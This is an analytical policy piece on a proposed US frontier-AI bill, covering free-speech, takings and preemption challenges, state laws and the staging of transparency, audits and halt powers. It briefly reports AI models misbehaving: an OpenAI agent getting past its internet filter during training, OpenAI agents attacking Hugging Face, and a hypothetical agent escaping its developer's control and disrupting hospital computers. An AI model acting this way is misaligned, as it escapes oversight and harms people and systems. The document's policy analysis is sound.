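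Outputs look more like ordinary speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit over her son's suicide, said she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The case settled before a court decided the question. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) argues that many outputs deserve protection. Mark and Scher mostly agree, because people use models to express themselves, but they doubt that a model has rights of its own. The law professor Peter Salib rejects protection for AI outputs, while Eugene Volokh emphasizes listeners, who can claim a right to receive even foreign propaganda.

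Developers could also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show under its own standards. Cedar could argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to answer some questions and refuse others. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that a social media company might not be expressing anything if it left decisions about posts to an AI system.

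The same case makes it hard to strike down section 8 as a whole. A challenger who claims that the whole section violates free speech must show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. An order to disconnect an AI agent that is hacking hospitals restricts hardly any speech, so most companies would have to challenge the particular order they received.

### Publishing weights and running a service

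Stopping a service is easier to defend than banning the publication of weights. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York officials use a public nuisance law to close a bookstore used for prostitution. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state was responding to the prostitution. An order that shuts down a model because it is attacking computers has a similar justification.

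*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is a helpful precedent for a halt power even if a court sees the model as a medium for speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. About 170 million Americans used the app, but the justices accepted the government's concern about China collecting their data. They applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law advance an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not restrict much more speech than necessary.

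The government would face a harder test if the order depended on the content of the model's output. Forbidding Cedar's model to answer questions about pathogens would restrict output by subject, which normally triggers strict scrutiny, so the government would need a compelling interest and a narrow restriction. It could rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution. Mark and Scher point out that the government did not have to prove either group in the case was planning an imminent attack.

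Mark and Scher also describe an objection to orders that require a developer to retrain its model. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models sometimes became malicious on unrelated subjects. Training for safety could likewise change answers that had nothing to do with the danger. An order that let Cedar choose among retraining the model, adding a separate filter and restricting access would be easier to defend.

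Adding one sentence to section 8 would help with most of these cases: "An order shall be no broader than necessary to prevent the catastrophic risk on which it rests." The bill allows partial orders but does not require the Secretary to prefer them.

The most serious speech problem for open weights is **prior restraint**, a government ban on expression before publication rather than punishment afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut down a newspaper as a public nuisance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication had to threaten "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people to justify a ban.

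In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power. The attacks of 2026 give the government better evidence about hacking, but it would still need to show that releasing a particular model threatened a disaster. It could more easily show that the damage would be irreparable once thousands of people had copied the weights.

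The Court has been more tolerant of licensing systems with good procedures. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to prove that a film was unprotected, to act within a short fixed time, and to get a prompt decision from a judge. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a permit system that does not depend on the content of speech does not need all of these safeguards.

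Section 8 puts the burden of proof on the Secretary at the department's hearing but does not meet the requirement of a prompt judicial decision. If a court treated weights as protected speech and the order as based on content, it would probably strike down the 45-day bar on ordinary review first. Mark and Scher's confidence that licensing could survive depends partly on developers having access to a judge, so it does not apply to this part of the bill.

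Congress could write a separate rule for orders against publishing weights, code or research. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court read a customs law to require the government to go to court within 14 days of seizing allegedly obscene material and to finish the case within 60 more. For weights, Congress could give the Secretary three business days to file a case and the court another 14 days to decide whether the ban should continue, with the weights kept private until then. These deadlines would burden the government little if its evidence was strong.

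### Compelled risk reports

The Secretary's evidence may come from reports that the law requires developers to write, and the First Amendment also limits compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that whether a reporting requirement survives a challenge depends largely on which standard the court applies.

The easiest standard for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements. The government can require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required clinics opposed to abortion to display notices about state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* standard because abortion was controversial. Companies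 have since used the decision to challenge other disclosure laws.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He used an intermediate standard, stricter than *Zauderer*, and said xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later. The company has appealed.

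Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act should be fairly safe from legal challenge, because the date and cause of an attack are facts. A description of a company's existing safety policy is probably safe too. A published assessment of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is more vulnerable. The federal appeals court for California blocked a law that required online businesses to assess how their products might harm children, on the ground that it made them give opinions about harmful content. In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) cites that case as a warning against requiring subjective or overly burdensome disclosures.

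Catastrophic risk differs from harmful content because a model's ability to break into a network is not an opinion about what people should read. The bill should still require companies to report test scores, methods and known failures before it requires an overall judgment of risk. It should also separate confidential reports to the government from public ones, and include a severability clause, under which the rest of the law stays in force if a court strikes down one part. A company that won the right not to publish its risk estimate would then still have to send its test results to the Under Secretary.

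### Compensation for a stopped model

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If the Secretary idled Cedar's 100,000 chips for 45 days, and then for 270 more under a final order with two renewals, Cedar would want the government to pay the rental cost, which alone would be about $2.3 billion.

A developer that sued for compensation over a halt would probably lose. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court held that they had no right to compensation because the government had not occupied or used the mines. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

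Judges apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978) to most temporary restrictions, looking at the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A developer that built a frontier model after Congress passed a halt law could hardly claim that it never expected an order. Its takings claim would be stronger if the law took effect in the middle of a training run, or if the Secretary kept renewing an order after Cedar had made the repair.

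The government may, however, owe compensation if it takes control of the property. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), it had to compensate a company whose mine it had seized and operated to avoid a strike. The same could apply if officials used Cedar's chips for their own work. Weights are probably trade secrets, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) held that the government can owe money for disclosing a trade secret it had promised to protect. Section 8 should forbid officials to use or share the weights they receive except to check compliance and test repairs.

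Winning a takings claim would get Cedar money but would not restart the model. Congress could pay more than the Constitution requires, for instance by covering direct costs when a court finds that the Secretary had no reasonable basis for an order. That would give the department a reason to check its evidence and make the procedure look fairer to a judge. The payment should not cover lost profits, which could be large enough to discourage justified orders.

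### Which challenges matter most

The table ranks the likely challenges to the bill as introduced, with 1 being the most serious. The ranks are judgments, since no court has tested the law.

| Challenge | Release | Internal use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Due process and access to a judge | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The order goes beyond the statute | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Compensation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
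| Delegation | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Commerce power | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Free speech is the main legal concern when the government halts a release, because a developer may want to publish the model's weights. If the Secretary only stopped Cedar from selling access to a model on its own servers, due process would be the greater concern.

Cedar's speech claim is weaker for internal use, which has no public audience, although it could argue that the order interfered with its research. Its best argument would be that it lost the use of its own property because of a preliminary finding that no judge could review. It could also dispute whether a model inside a closed laboratory posed an imminent danger.

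An order to halt training would be the hardest to justify under the bill's wording. The Secretary would have to show that an unfinished model was already a frontier model, that it was in commerce, and that continuing to train it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Better definitions would solve the first two problems. Proving the third would require evidence from the training run itself, such as an agent getting past its internet filter, as one of OpenAI's did in September. Even then, an order that removed the model's access to tools would be easier to defend than one that stopped all training, unless the Secretary could show that the model would remain dangerous without tools.

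## Fitting federal rules to state laws

A federal law has to fit with the state laws that already cover the same developers. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law, and Congress can choose to preempt other state laws too. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling forbids them to require more. For example, if federal law gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident, New York could demand the report within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

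A federal bill has had to include preemption because most of its Republican and industry supporters want federal rules that states cannot exceed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that preempted state AI laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan. He accepted new federal duties on developers in exchange for her support for limits on the states.

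### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Congress has repeatedly refused to block state AI laws without substantial federal rules to replace them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Later that year, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes plans for a third attempt, attached to children's online safety bills.

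Donald Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which it wanted Congress to enact.

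An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder one before any court ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. Pressure may have worked in Utah too. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Republican's frontier-safety bill, HB 286, passed a state House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

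Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of June 2026, offered much more in exchange for preemption. Its 45 sections covered frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. It would have made CAISI close to a regulator, protected some whistleblowers, and extended a law on sharing information about cyber threats. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years too, Broadband Breakfast reported.

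The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, such as training a model and deciding whether it is ready. Trahan's office acknowledged that this would displace California's AB 2013, which covers summaries of training data, and part of another California law on watermarks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Bullock warned that no earlier preemption statute had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how broadly courts would read it. He thought replacing the three state frontier laws with strong federal versions would be a reasonable deal, but that the draft preempted more than those laws.

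The sponsors narrowed the clause over the next seven weeks. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act names three subjects instead of all model development, but unlike the draft, it has no expiry date.

### What section 9 displaces

Section 9 of the bill before the US House of Representatives says that no state may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

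- **Risk transparency** covers what a developer discloses about catastrophic risks, including its policies and test results.
- **Third-party auditing** covers any outside assessment of how a developer manages those risks, and any approval it must obtain in connection with a release.
- **Incident reporting** covers reports to any government body about safety or security incidents.

States could still protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and use of AI, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. They could also regulate companies that deploy AI and people who use it, as long as they impose no duties on how developers train, evaluate or release models.

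Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The table assumes that courts accept that aim.

| State provision | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and model reports (all three laws) | Falls | Risk transparency |
| Incident reports to the state (all three laws) | Falls | Incident reporting |
| Illinois's outside audits | Falls | Third-party auditing |
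| SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk | Falls | The developer discloses risk assessments to a state |
| SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Unclear | It limits what a developer says but does not make it disclose anything |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Probably stands | Section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not employees |
| California's SB 813, on independent verification organizations | Depends | Stands if developers may choose whether to use one |
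| California's AB 1405, the registry of auditors | Probably stands | Its duties fall on auditors |
| California's AB 2013, on training data | Probably stands | The summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk |

Courts might not read the bill as its sponsors intend, because it does not define "new". The word could mean obligations that a state adopts after Congress passes the bill, in which case SB 53 would stay in force. It could also mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, in which case California could keep any duty that matched a federal duty. The phrase "adopt or enforce" favors the sponsors, since states enforce their existing laws, but they can also enforce laws they pass later. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin* (2016), the Supreme Court said it would follow the plain wording of an express preemption clause without presuming that state law survives, but the plain wording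 here supports more than one reading.

Any of these readings would create a problem for New York, because its Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act. A demanding rule issued after the federal law passed would be new even if the Act was not. Congress should delete "new" and state whether the clause covers laws already in force.

### Displacing more than the bill replaces

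The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. Federal law would not require a framework from a company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and no state could require one either. The gap would grow whenever the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold, because section 9 would still protect developers who no longer had federal duties.

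The incident-reporting paragraph is even broader, covering "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" with no minimum level of harm. Suppose a company sells hospitals a small model that reads X-rays, and a state requires makers of medical AI to report errors that injure patients. Section 9 could void that rule, even though the FRONTIER Act would require no report from the company. A general duty on hospitals to report injuries would survive. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warned in July that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

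To fix both problems, the clause should protect only developers that owe the corresponding federal duty, and only from state duties about catastrophic risk.

The clause is surprisingly weak in another direction, because it covers only disclosure, auditing and incident reports. It would not cover a state law that required developers to install a shutdown mechanism or forbade them to release a model without a particular safeguard. Section 8's exclusivity clause does not help developers either, because it binds only federal officials. California could therefore still require the safeguard after losing the power to require a risk report, but it could not require an outside check that the safeguard worked. A developer would argue that a shutdown or safeguard requirement obstructed the federal scheme and was preempted by implication. Congress should state in the text whether such requirements are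 preempted.

### The role left to state attorneys general

State attorneys general who opt in could receive reports, sue for penalties, and challenge excessive redactions in the IVOs' assessments. They would have no part in enforcing emergency orders.

A state must normally notify the US Attorney General before suing, and he may intervene. If he brings his own case over the same violations, the state's case stops until his ends. It can resume only if a court dismisses his case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore file a case, settle it cheaply and end the state's case too. Requiring a judge to find the settlement adequate would make that harder.

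States would opt in "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write but does not have to. If the Under Secretary wrote none, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in and that none could sue. Changing "may" to "shall" and adding a 180-day deadline would prevent this.

### The gap after enactment

Section 9 has no start date, so it would take effect when the bill became law, before most of the federal duties. The table shows the latest date for each step if the bill is enacted on 1 July 2027.

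| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| States lose their powers under section 9 | 1 July 2027 |
| The Secretary can issue emergency orders | 1 July 2027 |
| Developers publish transparency reports on new models | 1 July 2027 |
| The Under Secretary opens a channel for incident reports | 28 December 2027 |
| Large developers publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors | 1 July 2028 |
| Very large developers hire an IVO | One year after an IVO with room for a client gets a license |

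Suppose on 1 October 2027 Cedar, the invented company in the top tier, loses control of an agent. The agent disrupts a hospital's computers, a patient is injured, and Cedar stops the agent the same day. Under SB 53, Cedar would have to tell California by 16 October. If section 9 had displaced that duty, Cedar would have to file a federal report within 72 hours, but the channel the bill requires it to use might not exist for almost three more months. The separate duty to alert law enforcement applies only while an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and Cedar could say the risk had passed.

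Cedar could also stop following its safety framework on 2 July 2027. SB 53 makes a large developer comply with its own framework, and the federal version of that duty would not begin for another year. The transparency reports due that year would offer little assurance, because they would describe assessments made under a framework that federal law did not yet require.

The public would still have some protection, but nothing would require Cedar to tell any government what had happened. The patient could sue under ordinary injury law. California could prosecute fraud, and its whistleblower protections would probably still apply. The Secretary could halt a model, but might not hear about the danger in time. Some developers would keep their frameworks voluntarily, as they did before SB 53.

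ARI made the same objection about audits, which will take years to set up while preemption begins immediately. Congress could close the gap by adding this to section 9:

> Subsection (b) shall not apply to a Covered Subject Area until the Under Secretary certifies that the corresponding duties under this Act are in force. A State may continue to enforce its law with respect to conduct before that date.

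Developers would then have a reason to want the federal office staffed quickly, because their relief from state law would depend on it. The second sentence would also protect investigations already under way, such as California's inquiry into the OpenAI hack.

### Trahan's revision

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption", which would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so the details could change.

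A federal floor needs a way to decide which law is more protective. California gives developers longer than the July bill does to report most incidents. If California kept its deadline but added every unauthorized intrusion by a model to its list of incidents, its law would be less protective on timing but more protective on coverage. Comparing the laws as a whole would force a choice between them. The more protective rule on each point could be kept by comparing individual provisions, but companies would then have to follow parts of both laws.

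The medical privacy rules under HIPAA keep state provisions that are "more stringent" and define the phrase in detail. The financial privacy law of 1999 instead lets a federal agency decide whether a state's protection is greater. For frontier AI, a definition in the statute is safer, because an agency hostile to state rules could otherwise decide that they are all weaker than the federal ones.

The change to a floor also gives developers little in return, since a company that meets the federal standard usually meets a weaker state one anyway. Democrats could pass such a bill in the next House without Obernolte, but they would still need support from Republican senators and from a president who has spent a year trying to remove state laws.

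### Who wants preemption and who does not

Developers' trade groups argue that different rules in 50 states cost too much. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a debate on 1 December that small businesses suffer most and may leave some states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers wanted "a harmonized national approach" rather than preemption for its own sake. His association estimates that preemption would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

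That estimate concerns state AI laws generally, and the association counted 131 enacted in 2025. The case is weaker for frontier safety, because few companies train models above 10^26 operations and Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the three state laws as substantially identical. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said a patchwork of state laws could put America behind China. Three nearly matching reporting laws are unlikely to do that, though a dozen different ones might become a real burden.

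State officials say they acted because Congress did not. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to strike down state measures. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, was among the signers. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9 comes close to that division, but it would block the provisions on safety plans and incident reports in his bill, which he plans to reintroduce.

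Labor and consumer groups object to giving up state power before they know what the federal law will deliver. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, opposes preempting state authority over the development or use of AI. The Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Some critics have changed position as the preemption clause has narrowed. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Knowledge, a consumer group, among those objecting to the draft's preemption. The group later endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases.

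Conservatives are divided on preemption. The Washington Examiner reports that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, rejects it outright, and some of Trump's own supporters opposed the December order. Conservative votes matter because a bill with a ceiling loses Democrats and would fail if many Republicans also opposed it.

Congress could address much of the developers' complaint without setting a ceiling on state rules. A company that has to report the same incident to four governments on four forms has a fair complaint, and a single federal report that every state must accept would resolve it. SB 53 already allows California's emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. States could still require reports on incidents that the federal definition did not cover, just as California's own definition did not cover the Hugging Face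 attack.

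## Choosing the order and timing of the stages

Congress could introduce the four stages one at a time or together. The argument for introducing them one at a time is that each stage prepares for the next. Auditors can use incident reports to decide what to examine, and the Secretary of Commerce can use test results as evidence for a halt. Officials can also practice on easier work first. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a similar case for international incident reporting on 28 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* describes his plan for a small pilot, in which countries would agree on categories of incident, then work out how to share information securely, and only later consider a wider framework.

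If each stage must wait for the one before it, a delay in one delays all the later ones, while developers keep building more capable models. Reporting and testing could start together, because testers can measure a model's hacking ability without reading the developer's framework. Audits could follow once the frameworks are in place, since auditors need them to check compliance.

### What should trigger the next stage

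**A fixed date** gives companies and officials time to prepare. But Congress has to guess years ahead how fast the technology and the agency will move. If it guesses wrong, the duty takes effect either before anyone can enforce it or too late. Officials can also meet a deadline in name only. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the 1 August deadline for the June executive order's hacking benchmark appeared to slip, though the White House later said officials had met it. The details stayed secret, so more than two dozen advocates asked for them and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them, according to LaCasse.

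Using **a measured capability** as the trigger would start a stage when the danger appeared. The Center for American Progress says that Anthropic's development of Mythos prompted the June order, so a new capability has already changed federal policy, even though nobody had set a threshold. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests specifying now how much automation of AI research would pose severe risks. If companies passed that level, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research.

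A capability trigger requires someone to measure what models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI's agents can perform some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. OpenAI produced those results itself, so a legal trigger based on them would depend on the company's honesty until outsiders could check them. A capability trigger also can't start compulsory testing, because officials would need the tests to know when to start. It is better suited to the step from testing to an approval requirement.

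An incident gets politicians' attention. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Trump raised the possibility of further controls on AI development, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill, prompted largely by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction. LaCasse relays a report that they might introduce it within a week, but it was not among the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December.

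A law could avoid that loss of momentum by specifying in advance what follows an incident. For example, a developer whose model broke into someone else's computers might have to give outside testers access within 30 days. But the first serious incident could be the catastrophe itself, and a company has a reason to hide an incident if reporting it brings heavier duties. Public anger can also produce a badly aimed law. Noahpinion's article gives broad bans on new data centers as an example. Crowell & Moring report that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers in November. Those measures would do little about a model that a company had already trained.

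**A finding that the agency is ready** keeps a duty from taking effect before anyone can administer it. The risk is that an administration opposed to regulation never makes the finding, or makes it too easily. In July, the administration described Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for cybersecurity flaws, as a broad coordination system. By 14 August, Faegre Drinker notes, an official fact sheet had reduced it to sorting reports and removing duplicates for an existing platform. If a legal duty had depended on Gold Eagle being ready, this smaller version might have been enough to trigger it.

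Since each trigger fails in a different way, the best approach is to combine them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) does this for reporting inside a single national AI project. It would require reports at regular intervals, when computing passes set thresholds, and when staff detect worrying capabilities. For the FRONTIER Act, Congress could set a fixed date for each stage, let an incident bring it forward for the developer involved, and allow one short postponement. For adequacy assessments, it could add this to section 5(b):

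> The duty to retain an IVO shall begin no later than 21 months after enactment. The Under Secretary may postpone it once, by up to 180 days, after publishing the reasons and the Comptroller General's views on IVO capacity. If no IVO has capacity when the duty begins, the Under Secretary shall perform the assessments until one does.

The Comptroller General runs the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which would already be reporting on the IVO market. The role has to be advisory, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress could not give executive power to an officer it can remove.

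### The FRONTIER Act's calendar

The table uses the latest dates in the bill before the US House of Representatives. It assumes that the bill becomes law on 1 July 2027 and that, on 1 April 2028, the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client.

| Date | What starts or falls due | New information for the Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Emergency orders; transparency reports at release | Basic facts about new models |
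| 28 December 2027 | Core rules; channels for incident and internal-use reports | Confidential reports from developers |
| 1 July 2028 | Frameworks; hiring of compliance auditors; registration; first GAO report | Each large developer's risk thresholds and tests |
| 1 April 2029 | Very large developers must have hired an IVO | Possibly an early warning from an IVO |
| About 1 October 2029 | First regular IVO reports | Outside judgements of whether safeguards are adequate |

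The strongest power would therefore take effect first. The Secretary could halt a model on the day the bill passed, but might wait 27 months for the first regular report on whether a very large developer's safeguards were good enough. Until then, the evidence would come mainly from developers, the police, people who came forward, and any voluntary tests CAISI was still running.

Even the power to halt might not work on the first day. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing an order, but the bill creates that post, so at first nobody would hold it. A company could argue that an order issued without the consultation was invalid. Meanwhile, the exclusivity clause would already bar the rest of the government from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. For a few weeks, officials might have less power in an emergency than they had before the bill passed.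 The bill could solve this by letting the Secretary consult the head of CAISI until someone fills the post.

The December deadline is also very tight. The Under Secretary would have to write three sets of rules (on frameworks, on IVOs and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant) and open both reporting channels. Federal law requires a chance for public comment on the rules. If comments took 60 days and revisions another 45, the proposals would have to be out by 14 September 2027, only 75 days after enactment. The new office would need staff almost immediately, but the bill's only funding is registration fees, which don't start until July 2028 and cover only the cost of registration. Congress would have to appropriate money for the first year separately.

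The due date for the first annual summary of incidents, 1 January 2028, also makes little sense because it falls four days after the deadline for opening the channel that receives the reports. It would be better to require the summary a year after the channel opens.

### How far models could advance in 21 months

1 April 2029 is 21 months after enactment. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the length of tasks a model can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days if the count starts in 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter measure that requires an 80 percent success rate.

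If task length doubled every 4.2 months, it would grow 32-fold in 21 months. Doubling every seven months would make it grow 8-fold, and doubling every 89 days almost 150-fold. A model that could do a week's work on the day the bill passed might be able to do anywhere from two months' to nearly three years' work by April 2029.

That range is very wide, and the true figure could fall outside it. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent, and its longest measurements are unreliable. Progress could also slow before 2029. Task length isn't a direct measure of danger either, since the tests are largely software work and reveal little about abilities in other fields, such as biology. But even at the slowest of the three rates, task length would grow about sixfold between the licensing of an IVO in April 2028 and the due date of its first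 regular report. By then, the methods the Under Secretary approved could be badly out of date.

Some experts think severe harm is possible within the same period. Semafor describes an MIT survey of 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale harm. These are opinions about unprecedented events, so they shouldn't settle the timetable, but they are a reason to remove delays that serve little purpose.

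One such delay is that very large developers have a year after the first license to hire an IVO. A company that grows into the top tier later gets only 90 days. Giving everyone 90 days would move the deadline from 1 April 2029 to 30 June 2028, one day before the frameworks are due. The IVO could then start its assessment as soon as there was a framework to assess. This would work only if the first IVOs had enough staff to assess all the very large developers at once, which GAO could check beforehand.

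### What each stage needs before it starts

| Stage | What must be in place | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Secure reporting channel; staff who read every report; minimum rules for frameworks | California has a channel, but the federal one in the bill does not exist yet |
| Independent audit | Agreed audit methods; licensed IVOs; officials able to repeat some of their work | No federal licenses; a few small groups with experience |
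| Pre-deployment evaluation | Test methods; computers that cannot reach the internet; secure rooms and staff with clearances for weapons tests | CAISI has $10 million a year and an acting director; the NSA has a classified hacking benchmark |
| Halt authority | A senior official on call at all hours; technical experts; lawyers; a tested contact at each developer; hearing officers | Officials improvised with export controls in June |

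Transparency needs the least preparation. A secure form and a few people to read the reports would be enough to begin, so Congress could require the incident channel within 30 days and leave the detailed rules until December. Testing takes longer because few people have both a security clearance and experience with frontier models. Audits depend on private groups that may not hire staff until they know what the license will require, so the licensing rules should be among the first the office writes.

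Halting a model requires less equipment than testing one, but more rehearsal. At any hour, someone at the Commerce Department has to know whom to call at the developer, and the person who answers needs the authority to shut the model down.

### Whether to create the halt power early

The main reason to create the power early is that the government will intervene even without it. Before the June export controls, the White House had already asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, officials were apparently worried about the wrong people gaining access to the model's hacking ability, and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both new customers and the government. The article points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model's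 release. A statute would at least require a written reason and allow a company to appeal. Congress is also more likely to write a careful law before an emergency than during one.

But an inexperienced office with little information might stop a useful model because of one misleading test and then lose in court, which would make later Secretaries reluctant to act even with good evidence. Developers may also share less with an office that can shut them down, at least until the reporting duties begin.

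Congress could reduce these risks by starting with a smaller power. From the day of enactment, the Secretary could issue provisional orders lasting up to 45 days. Until the Under Secretary was in office and the department had published its methods for judging an imminent risk, the Secretary would need approval from the federal district court in Washington for anything beyond that. The judge would have to decide a technical dispute without much guidance, but both sides would have had 45 days to collect evidence. Developers should also have to answer the Secretary's questions about a model within 48 hours, starting on the day of enactment, so that the Secretary can find out what is happening.

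### Who wants which stages

The table shows what the main participants in the debate have asked for.

| Participant | Transparency | Independent audit | Testing before release | Halt authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | No new statute; used export controls in June |
| OpenAI | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Shared rules on when to stop, with no government power specified |
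| Anthropic | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Yes, through a judge in its draft bill |
| Leadership Now Project | Mandatory incident reports | Not among its reported demands | Not among its reported demands | Yes, over release |
| Sanders and Casar | Left to a new department | Left to a new department | Left to a new department | A pause comes first |

**The Trump administration** relies on voluntary arrangements because it does not want the United States to lose its lead over China (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Voluntary measures can also start sooner. The White House accord gives developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors, 18 months before the FRONTIER Act would require compliance auditors on the calendar above. However, no law requires developers to cooperate with the auditors they hire under the accord.

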